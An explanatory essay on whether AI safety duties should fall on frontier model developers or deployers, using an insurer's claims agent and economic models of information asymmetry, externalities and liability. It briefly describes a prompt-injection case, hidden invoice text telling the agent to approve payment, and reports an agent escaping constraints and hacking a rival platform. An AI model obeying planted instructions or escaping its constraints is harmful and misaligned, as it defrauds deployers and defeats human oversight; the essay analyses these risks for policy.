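# Developers or deployers: where AI safety regulation should fall, given who knows what about the risks

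## The AI supply chain and the argument over who should carry safety duties

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Training one costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American firms do so. Most organisations that use these models, such as hospitals, banks and ministries, had no part in making them. They buy access to a model and use it in their own work.

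If the resulting system harms someone, at least two organisations could have acted beforehand, and lawmakers must decide which of them should carry the duty. American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Courts face the same problem after harm has occurred. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of how existing law can hold companies along the supply chain accountable for what their models do.

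### From the developer to the third party

The chain begins with the developer, the company that trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. A downstream developer adapts that model or builds a product on it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished AI system in its own work or service. It is also an enterprise buyer, since it is a customer of the developer. End users work with the system or talk to it. A third party is someone who neither sold nor bought the system but is harmed by it.

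Curl and Rozenshtein describe a longer chain, with chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers before the developer. They also include the marketplaces and social networks through which an AI system's output takes effect in the world. The dispute over safety duties mostly concerns the part of the chain between developer and deployer.

One firm can hold several of these roles. Google rents out cloud computing, supplies data through YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind and runs the Gemini application. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise lawmakers to regulate companies according to the function they perform. Google would then be regulated as a developer for its models and as a deployer for the Gemini application.

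Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes between AI systems that an organisation builds in-house, systems that call another company's model through an application programming interface (API), and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a particular customer. With an API, the buyer's software sends requests to a model that stays on the supplier's machines. According to Brown, deployers need information from companies further up the chain to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report faults to the supplier, who is often the one able to fix them. Some small firms lack the access or bargaining power to get either.

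The maker of a task-specific AI system knows what it is for and often works with the customer (*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, 2025). The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, cannot foresee many of its uses, and those uses change the product itself.

The vocabulary is unsettled. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the intermediate firm that adapts a model, called a downstream developer above, and "user" for the organisation at the end of the chain. Even "model" lacks a fixed meaning. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes limiting the word to the trained parameters and their architecture, and notes that Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filters. A duty that applied only to the model, under this narrow definition, would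 not cover those filters.

### An insurer builds a claims agent

Suppose an insurer buys access to a frontier model by API and builds a claims-handling agent on it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with limited human oversight. This one reads the claim form, the photographs and the policy, asks the claimant for missing documents, and recommends payment or refusal. It can pay claims below a certain sum without human approval.

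The insurer is an enterprise buyer, a downstream developer and a deployer. Its claims staff are end users, and so are policyholders if the agent answers them directly. A policyholder whose valid claim the agent refuses is also a third party to the sale of the AI, because they bought only insurance. A cyclist who claims against an insured driver is even further removed, because they have no contract with either company.

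| Decision | Who makes it | What it settles for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | What the model can do, and how it tends to treat an ambiguous or deceptive document |
| Safeguards | Developer | Which requests the model refuses, and what misuse the developer's monitoring looks for |
| Updates | Developer | When the model underneath the agent changes |
| Purpose | Insurer | Whether the agent sorts claims, recommends an outcome or decides |
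| Permissions | Insurer | Whether it can open customer files, send letters or release money |
| Data | Insurer | Which claims records, policies and medical reports it receives |
| Human review | Insurer | Which decisions a claims handler must approve first |

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) similarly divides risk work according to access and capability. Developers do the testing that requires direct access to the model or its training data, and pass on what others need to know. Downstream firms take the tasks for which they have better information or means. *Law at the Speed of AI* cautions that recording the insurer as owner of the finished system would not by itself make the insurer responsible for layers it cannot control.

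In practice the developer's contract also governs some of what the insurer does. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, and the company monitors customers' use to enforce it. An earlier version listed insurance claims processing and coverage decisions among those uses. According to Armilla's *Evolving Generative AI Usage Policies Create New Uncertainties for Insurers*, it required a qualified professional to review each decision before it became final. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* has since clarified that the high-risk requirements apply where the model's output faces consumers, not to dealings between businesses. Under a policy since superseded, Anthropic also held the business customer responsible for the accuracy of what it passed on to consumers. The developer can require human review, but the insurer has to staff it,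 and a reviewer with two hundred files a day may approve whatever the agent proposes.

Either firm could often have prevented the same harm. Suppose a claimant uploads a repair invoice with hidden text telling the agent to approve the claim, and the agent pays. The developer might have trained the model to ignore instructions inside documents. The insurer might have barred the agent from making payments, or required a claims handler to approve them.

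Other risks are easier to address at one end of the chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that work on the model itself is the more reliable way to stop an agent from reproducing sensitive training data, since otherwise every downstream firm would have to build an overlapping safeguard. It also argues that a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone connects a model to particular tools in a particular workplace.

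In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. With better models and oversight tools, a second trial in Anthropic's own offices went much better than the first. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. This is an anecdote about two offices, but it is relevant to an insurer whose claimants could gain money by fooling its agent. The insurer also could not learn from official testing of the model how its own agent will perform. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, looks for ways around the guardrails of frontier models, but Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers not builders* points out that the institute does not assess a model's effects on specific organisations or industries.

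### Rules, liability and duties to inform

A rule before harm requires or forbids something in advance, for example by requiring that a model be tested before its release. Liability after harm makes a firm pay for damage that has occurred. A duty to inform requires a firm to tell buyers, regulators or the public what it knows about a system.

Lawmakers can impose any of these interventions on either firm, so choosing one doesn't settle whom it should bind. They could require the developer to test its model for resistance to hidden instructions, or require the insurer to have a person approve every refusal. A claimant's lawsuit could name one company or both. Lawmakers could also require the developer to tell the insurer about known failures, and the insurer to tell the claimant that an AI system handled the file.

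Curl and Rozenshtein note that the categories partly overlap, because the prospect of paying damages also makes firms careful beforehand. They find prevention more valuable where the harm is irreversible, but it requires lawmakers to predict harms, which is hard for a technology with so many uses. Under preventive rules, firms pay for compliance first and typically pass the cost on to consumers, whereas under liability the victim bears the loss first and must sue to recover it. If the insurer's agent underpays ten thousand claimants by a small sum each, few of them will find it worth suing, however large the total.

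Duties to inform have the widest support. Curl and Rozenshtein call them the most common type of state-level intervention aimed at model developers, and note that experts who fear an AI catastrophe and experts who dismiss that fear have both called for more transparency.

### Two arguments with one premise in common

Much of the policy debate is about whether to regulate models or their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that advocates of rules on use want developers to be free to experiment, while advocates of rules on models want to concentrate the cost of compliance on developers so that everyone else can adopt AI freely. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), gives another reason for regulating uses: the creator of a general-purpose tool cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm, any more than the maker of a web browser can.

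Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to large developers as companies, partly because the model features that might trigger a rule go out of date quickly. They set aside narrow systems for single tasks, such as processing insurance claims. The insurer's agent only partly fits that category, since its task is narrow but it runs on a frontier model.

A separate, economic argument is that the duty should fall where the market for AI fails to deliver enough safety. Two versions of this argument lead to opposite conclusions.

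Version A places the duty on buyers and deployers:

- A1. Buyers cannot judge how risky a frontier model is.
- A2. They therefore do not reward safer models with higher prices or more custom, so the failure lies on the demand side of the market.
- A3. Intervention should act on the side where the failure lies.
- A4. A duty on buyers and deployers would correct the failure, because they would investigate more and demand more, and developers would respond.
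- Conclusion: safety duties should fall on buyers and deployers.

In the running example, the insurer chooses the cheaper of two models because it cannot tell which is more likely to reject valid claims. If the law required the insurer to check this before deployment, it would have a reason to ask the two developers, who would then have a reason to prepare an answer.

Version B places the duty on developers:

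- B1. Developers hold the knowledge about the risks of their models.
- B2. They do not bear the full cost of the harm, part of which falls on third parties, so they supply too little safety and the failure lies on the supply side.
- B3. Intervention should act on the side where the failure lies.
- B4. A duty on developers would make the finished system safer, even after deployers had adjusted to it.
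- Conclusion: safety duties should fall on developers.

In this case, the developer knows how often its model follows instructions hidden in documents, but it loses little when a claimant is harmed as a result. A law would require the developer to act on what it knows.

A3 and B3 are the same premise, and neither conclusion follows without it. A4 and B4 usually go unstated. Version A needs A4 because, under A1, buyers can't judge the thing the conclusion makes them answerable for. Version B needs B4 because the developer's model is only one part of the system that finally handles the claim.

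The factual premises are compatible. A1 and B1 can describe the same gap in knowledge from opposite sides, and a market can fail on both sides at once, in which case the shared premise would assign duties to both. B1 also needs to specify what the knowledge is about. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, write that the people who understand AI best are overwhelmingly those who build and sell it, but they are comparing those people with slow-moving government institutions. Gardhouse and colleagues do compare developers with downstream firms, and credit developers with greater technical expertise and downstream firms with a better understanding of how and where the system will run.

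The sections on information asymmetry and on enterprise buyers test A1 and B1 by examining who knows what about a frontier model and how much a well-resourced customer can find out. The section on market failures covers A2 and B2. The section on prices, contracts and insurance covers A4, which concerns whether pressure on the insurer would ever reach the developer.

B4 depends on how each firm reacts to a rule on the other. A researcher who worked with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari on a game-theoretic study argues in Fast Company Middle East that debates over which single actor is best placed to prevent harm "miss the point", because a rule directed at one company can change what the others do. The section on those reactions examines the model behind that claim, which is also relevant to A4.

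The shared premise competes with another principle, that a duty should rest on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost. A later section compares the two. The section on disclosure, audits and certification then examines whether better information could make A1 false, and the section on current laws compares both conclusions with the duties that legislators have imposed.

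## What information asymmetry means, and who knows what about a frontier model

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other cannot easily find out. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that such a gap can stop a market from working even when every sale would benefit both sides. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) judged in its background paper for that year's economics prize that probably no other article had contributed more to its field.

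Akerlof's example is the used car market, where a bad car is called a "lemon" in American slang. In his formal model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a potential buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should change hands. But buyers see only the price. At a price of p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 0.75p, which is less than the price. Since this is true at any price, nobody buys. If both sides could see the quality, the average sale would create a gain of half a unit.

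### A careful and a careless developer

The same reasoning works with two kinds of frontier model. Suppose a careful developer spends 70 to supply the insurer with a model that is worth 100 to it. A careless developer spends 40 on a model worth 50. Either sale creates value: 30 if the developer is careful, 10 if it is careless. Buyers cannot tell the models apart, but they know the share of developers that are careful, s. The most they will pay is the average worth of a model:

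100s + 50(1 − s) = 50 + 50s

A careful developer needs at least 70, so it stays in the market only if 50 + 50s ≥ 70, or s ≥ 0.4. The table assumes that developers can charge the most buyers will pay.

| Share of careful developers | Price | Careful developer's margin | Careless developer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 10 | 40 |
| 50% | 75 | 5 | 35 |
| 40% | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| 30% | 65 | −5 | 25 |

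If only 30% of developers are careful, the careful ones lose 5 on every sale and leave the market. Buyers then know that every remaining model was built carelessly, and the price drops to 50. Trade continues, unlike in Akerlof's car market, because even a carelessly built model is worth more to the buyer than it costs the developer. But each sale now creates a combined gain of only 10 for the buyer and developer, instead of the 30 they could have had from a carefully built model.

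Developers also have a reason to become careless. If six out of ten are careful and one of them stops, it saves 30 in costs while the price falls only from 80 to 75. Its margin rises from 10 to 35, and the other nine developers lose 5 each. Akerlof observed that in such markets the return on good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. Once two more developers do the same, the remaining careful ones leave the market.

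Akerlof's example exaggerates the problem for frontier AI, where developers are few and well known and can charge different prices. He also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere. However, customers can retaliate only for faults they eventually notice.

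### Hidden quality and hidden conduct

In the example, buyers cannot see the quality of the model at the time of sale. Economists call the result adverse selection, because the terms on offer drive the better models out of the market. The informed party can also be the buyer. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. As premiums rose, the people still willing to pay were increasingly those who expected to fall ill.

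Moral hazard concerns what a party does after the deal, when the other side can't watch. An API sale creates ample opportunity for it because the model stays on the developer's machines. The developer could cut back its monitoring for misuse, or update the model without testing it again on insurance documents. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) finds that companies selling access to large language models have the opportunity and a significant incentive to overcharge, in a market where a growing number of small providers have little reputation to lose. That finding is about billing rather than safety, but the paper also cites precedents in other industries, including car makers that falsified emissions data despite heavy regulation.

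The developer also can't see what the insurer does. The insurer can promise that a qualified person will review every refusal and then let its staff approve the refusals in bulk.

A test before the sale can reveal hidden quality, but it cannot show how the developer will behave six months later. To manage that risk, the insurer needs continued monitoring or a contract under which the developer loses money when something goes wrong.

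### An experiment with simulated AI systems

Akerlof's buyers can't judge an individual car, but they know the average quality of the cars on sale. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people choosing among AI systems learn the systems' average quality. The 330 participants, recruited through the online panel Prolific, made 30 decisions each, ten per task: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine.

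Participants could answer each question themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, while bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, depending on the condition. The software renewed the pool after each decision, so participants couldn't find a good system and keep using it. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

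One group of 150 saw only the systems' names. Another 150 also saw an accuracy score. A low score always meant a lemon, but a third of the lemons had high scores too. The last 30 participants faced nine lemons and also saw a data-quality rating, which identified the good system with certainty.

With six lemons in the pool, a system with a high score had a two-in-three chance of being good. Erlei and colleagues calculated that this changed the expected result of delegating from a loss of 3 coins per decision to a gain of 3, assuming people working alone would be right 55% of the time.

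Participants without scores overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback did not correct this. Scores did not change how often people delegated, but they helped people pick better systems. With three lemons, scores added 36 coins per ten decisions, equivalent to a little over one more correct answer. With six lemons, they added 24 coins. With nine, the gain of 8 coins was not statistically significant.

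In the regression by Erlei and colleagues, the scores recovered about two-thirds of the loss from doubling the number of lemons from three to six. Compared with participants who faced three lemons without scores, those who faced six earned 39 fewer coins per task without scores and 14 fewer with them. The researchers' own claim, that the scores almost entirely made up for the doubling, is more favourable than this result. Even the group that could identify the good system with certainty delegated only 58% of its decisions.

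These results suggest that the market in the worked example could also fail because buyers misjudge how many developers are careful. If 20% of developers are careful but buyers believe that 60% are, they will pay 80 for models worth 60 on average. Careful developers then stay, but buyers lose money and careless developers profit. If 60% are careful but buyers believe that only 30% are, they will offer 65, and careful developers will leave a market that could have supported them.

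The experiment did not test whether good sellers leave, because prices were fixed and no real sellers took part. It is also a weak guide to how firms behave, because most participants knew little about the tasks and were playing for small sums, whereas an insurer has specialists and deals repeatedly with a handful of developers. A later section looks at how well such buyers do. Erlei and colleagues review mixed evidence on professionals. Endoscopists combined AI advice sensibly with their own judgement, while radiologists made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain.

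Quality in the experiment meant accuracy and good training data. Erlei and colleagues warn that safety is harder to measure and communicate, and that people might underestimate safety risks even with full disclosure. The participants' task was also easier than an insurer's in one respect, because they learned after every decision whether the answer was right.

### Faults that customers notice and faults that they don't

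Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which people can inspect before buying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only afterwards (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality remains expensive to judge even after purchase.

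A frontier model has qualities of all these kinds. Its price and speed are search qualities, and Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information* that advertising can inform buyers about such qualities directly. Many ordinary errors are experience qualities. The insurer will notice within weeks if the claims agent often misreads handwritten invoices, provided someone checks a sample of files. Wrongful refusals are harder to detect because a claimant who gives up leaves no sign that the agent made a mistake. They are a credence quality unless the insurer reopens some refused claims.

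A single customer can hardly judge the risk of rare, severe failures from its own experience. Suppose the insurer handles 20,000 claims a year and is choosing between two models. One causes a disaster once in 100,000 claims, the other once in a million. The insurer has an 82% chance of a year without a disaster using the worse model and a 98% chance using the better one. It therefore learns very little from such a year about which model it has bought.

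A developer with a thousand such customers could easily see the difference, since over 20 million claims it should expect about 200 disasters with the worse model and 20 with the better one. The developer can count them only if its customers detect and report them, because it sees the text passing through its model but doesn't know whether a claim was valid.

These odds also assume that failures happen at random. But once one claimant finds hidden text that fools the agent, others can copy it, so there might be hundreds of false payments after a year without incident.

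Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use "credence good" slightly differently, to mean a good whose seller knows better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs. A mechanic can therefore do too little work, do too much, or charge for work they never did. Similarly, the insurer may not know whether it needs a developer's most expensive model to sort claims or whether a cheaper one would work just as well.

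Their model shows that prices can keep such sellers honest if three conditions hold. Customers must be similar to one another, it must be efficient for the firm that diagnoses the problem to fix it as well, and customers must be able to verify which service they received or hold the seller liable if it was inadequate. Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. Insurers and hospitals run different risks with the same model, and API customers can do little on their own to verify how much safety work went into the model. Liability could replace verification, but only for failures that someone notices and can trace to the model.

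### Who lacks which knowledge

The developer knows more than its customers about some matters and less about others. In the running example, the main gaps are these:

| Who knows more | Who knows less | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Insurer | How it trained the model, what its evaluations found, which failures it has seen with other customers |
| Insurer | Developer | What the agent is for, what it can do without approval, which files it reads, who works with it |
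| Developer and insurer | Regulator | Test results, contracts, internal warnings and incidents that neither firm has reported |
| Developer and insurer | Claimant | Whether an AI handled the claim, how often it makes mistakes, whether a person checked the result |

Reed and colleagues describe the first two gaps in similar terms and conclude that no single company has a complete picture. A firm at the end of the chain may not know of faults that someone further up has already found. Their paper is a legal analysis and doesn't measure what firms know. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research.

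Regulators may also be unable to tell who was in practice responsible for a decision when an AI system acts by itself. Reed and colleagues quote this warning from the Mills Review (2026), a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. But regulators can learn things that individual firms cannot. If they collect incident reports from several developers, they can see whether a failure affects one model or all of them.

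Third parties also have some knowledge of their own. A claimant whose roof did blow off knows that the refusal was wrong, while both firms may have counted the case as a success. Complaints are therefore a source of safety information, although claimants who do not know that an AI handled their claim have less reason to suspect a systematic fault.

Estimating a single risk often requires several of these pieces of information. Consider the repair invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to approve payment. Suppose one in a thousand claims contains such text, the model obeys it 5% of the time, and the agent can pay 40% of claims without human approval. A million claims would then include 1,000 attempts, of which 50 would fool the model and 20 would lead to false payments. The developer can measure how often its model obeys hidden text, and the insurer knows how many claims the agent can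 pay by itself, but at the outset neither knows how many claimants will try.

Who knows more therefore depends on the fact in question and the two parties being compared. Versions A and B of the economic argument both start from the developer's advantage over its customers. Someone who started instead from the insurer's knowledge of permissions and staffing would describe the developer as the uninformed party, and could use the same reasoning to locate the failure elsewhere.

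### When neither firm knows the risk

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a deployer may be unaware of risks that other firms have built into its system. The supplier may withhold what it knows, usually for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise from the way several firms' technologies interact, in which case it may not appear until the system is in use. Only the first case is an information asymmetry. In the other two, the supplier and the deployer are both unaware of the risk, so a duty to disclose would reveal little.

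Developers cannot find out why a model did something simply by asking it. The model will give a plausible explanation, but Reed and colleagues note that the explanation need not reflect how it reached its decision. They add that because an agent chooses its own means to a goal, its actions can be unpredictable, and it may even escape constraints that stand in its way. Their example is a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

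Akerlof showed that trade survives when buyers and sellers have the same estimates of quality, even uncertain ones, so shared ignorance does not produce a market for lemons. Suppose every model costs 60 to supply, half turn out to be worth 100 and half 50, and neither side can tell which is which. Buyers will pay up to 75 and developers will accept anything above 60, so both sides keep trading. The average sale creates 15 in value, but half the buyers receive a model worth less than it cost to supply.

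A test that identified the bad models before anyone supplied them would raise the average gain to 20, because developers would withhold the bad half and each of the others would create 40. The test would therefore be worth up to 5 per model, before counting any harm to third parties. Disclosure alone would add nothing, because the developer has no results to disclose until someone runs the test.

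Who should investigate a risk depends on where it arises. A developer can study in general how its model responds to hidden instructions. If the danger comes from connecting the model to the insurer's payment system, a realistic test requires both the model and that system, so the two firms have to cooperate or give someone else access. Unless whoever runs the test passes on the results, shared ignorance becomes information asymmetry. A developer that must disclose whatever it finds, but has no duty to look, may run fewer tests.

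## Market failures on the demand side and on the supply side

An insurer that knew everything about a model would still pay only to avoid its own losses. Better information would therefore make the claims agent safer only where the insurer bears the harm.

A demand-side failure occurs when buyers don't reward safety they would want, because they can't see it, misjudge it or lack the skill to ask for it. A supply-side failure occurs when developers provide too little safety even to informed buyers, because others bear the harm or because competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage. A problem is on the demand side if it would disappear once the buyer knew everything relevant about the model and acted in their company's interest.

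### What an informed insurer would pay for

Suppose the model behind the claims agent has a flaw that causes $10 million of expected harm, meaning probability times loss, summed over all possible losses. Of this, $2 million falls on the insurer and $8 million on third parties. Removing the flaw would cost the developer $3 million, so the net gain across all parties would be $7 million.

An insurer that does not know about the flaw offers the developer nothing to fix it. An informed insurer offers at most $2 million, and the developer would still lose $1 million by accepting, so the flaw remains in both cases. If the insurer had to cover all $10 million, it would pay up to that amount and the developer would profit from the fix, so informing the insurer would be enough to get the flaw fixed.

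Let b be the buyer's expected loss, t the expected loss of third parties and c the cost of the repair. The repair is worthwhile if c < b + t, but an informed buyer will pay for it only if c ≤ b. When b < c < b + t, the buyer won't pay for a worthwhile repair, even with full information. Throughout the table, the total harm is $10 million and the repair costs $3 million.

| Insurer's expected loss | Third parties' expected loss | Most an informed insurer would pay | Does the developer remove the flaw? |
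|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0 | $10m | Yes |
| $4m | $6m | $4m | Yes |
| $2m | $8m | $2m | No |

If the insurer stands to lose $4 million, it also protects third parties by protecting itself, even though they bear most of the harm. An externality, a cost to third parties that is not included in the price, therefore causes a supply-side failure only when the buyer stands to lose less than the repair costs.

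The number of customers also affects how much a developer can earn from a repair. If two insurers use the same model and each stands to lose $2 million from a flaw in it, the developer can fix the flaw once and charge each insurer $1.5 million. If a flaw harms only third parties, no buyer has a reason to pay for the repair, however many buyers there are.

Whether a failure lies on the demand side or the supply side depends partly on who is liable. If courts made the insurer compensate every victim, the $8 million would become the insurer's own loss, and an informed insurer would pay for the repair.

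### Why buyers may reward too little safety

The previous section showed how careless developers can undercut careful ones when buyers cannot verify quality. Buyers may also misjudge the risks they can see. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat uncertainty about AI risk as a market failure in itself, because firms fail to measure and reduce the private costs of AI and to price its externalities. They describe a firm's decision to invest in AI with a standard formula:

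risk-adjusted value = E − λσ

Here E is the average return the firm expects, σ measures how widely the possible returns vary, and λ measures how strongly the firm dislikes uncertainty. Suppose the insurer expects the claims agent to save $5 million a year, with σ at $8 million and λ at 0.7. The risk-adjusted value is 5 − (0.7 × 8), or minus $0.6 million, so the insurer does not buy. If testing reduced σ to $4 million, the value would rise to $2.2 million and the insurer would buy.

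Tomei and colleagues warn that firms underestimate σ or their own λ when enthusiasm for AI runs high. If the insurer's managers acted as though λ were 0.3, they would value the untested agent at $2.6 million and buy it. Poor information can thus lead to too much adoption as well as too little. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper for the Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) similarly expect that firms unable to identify safe AI will buy either something riskier than they would like or nothing.

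This calculation omits harm to third parties because, as Tomei and colleagues note, E covers only the firm's private return unless someone adds the externalities. They argue that insurance, audits, procurement standards and investors' checks can reduce uncertainty about AI risk, but they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. Their formula supports the demand-side thesis for losses the insurer bears, but it gives the insurer no reason to spend $3 million on a flaw that costs it $2 million.

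Some demand-side failures would persist even if the developer disclosed everything. The insurer may receive detailed test results but employ nobody who can interpret them. Or its claims director may earn a bonus for cutting processing times this year, while the losses from the flaw will appear in three years, after the director has moved on. The director may understand the risk and still refuse to pay for a safer model. This is a demand-side failure because the insurer would gain from paying, but the remedy is to change how it rewards its managers.

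### Externalities and optimistic developers

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model of a single AI developer selling to many identical households. Using the software can harm the user, such as through manipulation, and can harm everyone else, such as by making fraud easier.

Let u be the value of the software to a user, h the harm that users expect to suffer from their own use, and e the expected harm that each additional user causes to every household. The developer can charge u − h. Setting aside what it might learn from a trial, it will release the software if

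u − h ≥ χe

where χ is 1 if the developer suffers the same harm as a household and 0 if it suffers none. With N households, release benefits society only if

u − h ≥ (N + χ)e

Suppose there are a million households, the net benefit is $100 per user, and each additional user causes a tenth of a cent of harm to every household. Each user then causes $1,000 of harm in total, but the developer compares its $100 with at most a tenth of a cent, so it releases the software.

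Households' beliefs about harm to others do not affect the price. A household that knows about the wider harm still buys, because it suffers from everyone else's use whether or not it buys. Informing buyers would therefore not prevent the release.

In this model, making the developer pay for harm after it occurs solves the problem if the developer and society agree about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society, so they expect to pay less than they should. Suppose the law made the developer in the $10 million example liable for all the harm to third parties, but the developer thought that harm was only a tenth as likely as it really is. It would expect to pay $0.8 million in damages. Even with $2 million from an informed insurer, it would expect a repair costing $3 million to bring a benefit of only $2.8 million, and would leave the flaw in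 place.

A tax set in advance could correct for the developer's optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. Developers would have reason to feign pessimism, because the corrected tax is lower for pessimists. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a rule under which the regulator either permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users and uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release.

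The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. Its case for this rule assumes that developers are the ones who misjudge the risk. It measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator were too pessimistic, the same rule could keep useful software off the market. The model also includes no deployers. It shows why informed buyers cannot remove an externality, but not whether a duty on the insurer would work better than one on the developer.

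### When a developer could not pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes, so liability does not fully deter it. Suppose the $8 million of expected harm to third parties is a 1% chance of an $800 million disaster. A developer with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $0.5 million. Together with the insurer's $2 million, this is too little to justify the repair. The repair is worthwhile only for a developer with more than $100 million to lose.

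*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental liability as strong evidence that this effect is real. To see whether it applies to frontier AI, Trout asked which companies could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. He found it extremely unlikely that such a claim would exhaust the assets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, but plausible that it would bankrupt many of the start-ups. For OpenAI and Anthropic, much would depend on whether investors supplied more money after a disaster. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but it did not fund the research.

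Trout's figures are from 2025 and already out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that it had passed $65 billion. That much revenue would make a $20 billion claim easier to survive. But Trout chose $20 billion because it is near the limit of commercial insurance. A catastrophe could cost far more, and a developer that could pay $20 billion might still be judgment-proof against a $500 billion loss.

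Trout previously treated judgment-proofness as the main distortion in the industry, but now thinks others matter at least as much. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash against a major accident, and doubts that their chief executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, would behave much differently. This is an appeal to intuition, but the simple theory leaves out things a chief executive cares about, including future profits and the company's position in the race.

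### Races and research that rivals can copy

Competition can improve safety when customers notice the result. Trout expects developers to spend heavily on reducing hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact, because a company that solved the problem would win customers. His review of the economic literature also includes economic models in which close rivals overspend on product safety to take business from each other.

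He expects the opposite for rare catastrophes. Preventing them brings no reliable commercial advantage and uses money that could have gone into a more capable model. A start-up that depends on investors may also be more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than by losing a lawsuit. Spending on precautions then reduces the distant risk of losing a lawsuit but increases the immediate risk of falling behind.

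The evidence that developers neglect such risks is suggestive. Trout cites news reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research should have a higher priority. The survey measures expert opinion and does not compare what developers spend on safety with what would be efficient.

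Some races of this kind are demand-side failures. If a rare fault would cost the insurer enough to justify fixing it, an informed insurer would pay extra for a developer that had taken the time to prevent it, and careful developers would gain a competitive advantage. But even informed customers would not reward care that protects only third parties, so in those cases the race would continue.

Safety research creates another supply-side problem if rivals can copy it. Suppose a new training method costs $30 million to develop and would be worth $5 million to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $50 million, but none would gain enough to pay for the method alone. Informed customers might pay more for a model trained this way, but once every rival had copied the method, competition would push the extra charge down and the inventor might never recover its costs. Trout expects AI safety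 research to have this problem because most of it consists of ideas and algorithms, which spread easily, and because its costs come before any sale.

Developers also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that one company's accident could damage them all, so they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout sees a similar danger for AI developers. Each has an incentive to rely on the others' caution, because it keeps all the savings from its own carelessness but shares the damage to the industry's reputation with its competitors.

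Competition between developers can also keep buyers uninformed. According to *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a short commentary by the Indian think tank Takshashila, a company that discloses misuse of its product risks its valuation and reputation, while competitors that stay silent go unpunished. If that is right, buyers know too little partly because developers have an incentive to stay silent, and telling buyers to ask more questions may not get them answers.

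### Which customers ask for safety

The pressure on a developer also depends on who its customers are. Gertz and Kilcrease distinguish four markets for AI and expect them to differ in their demand for safety. They drew on documents and dozens of confidential interviews with people in industry, government and civil society, so their conclusions are informed expectations rather than measurements.

| Market | Why the user might want safety | What the user might neglect |
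|---|---|---|
| Companies | Legal liability, reputation, disruption of their own work | Risks to national security and to people outside the company |
| Consumers | Theft of their own data | Their contribution to wider cybersecurity risks |
| Governments | Lethal errors in military use, responsibility for national disasters | Misuse of AI by the government itself |
| The developer itself | Losses to its own business | Harm to outsiders from accidents or leaks |

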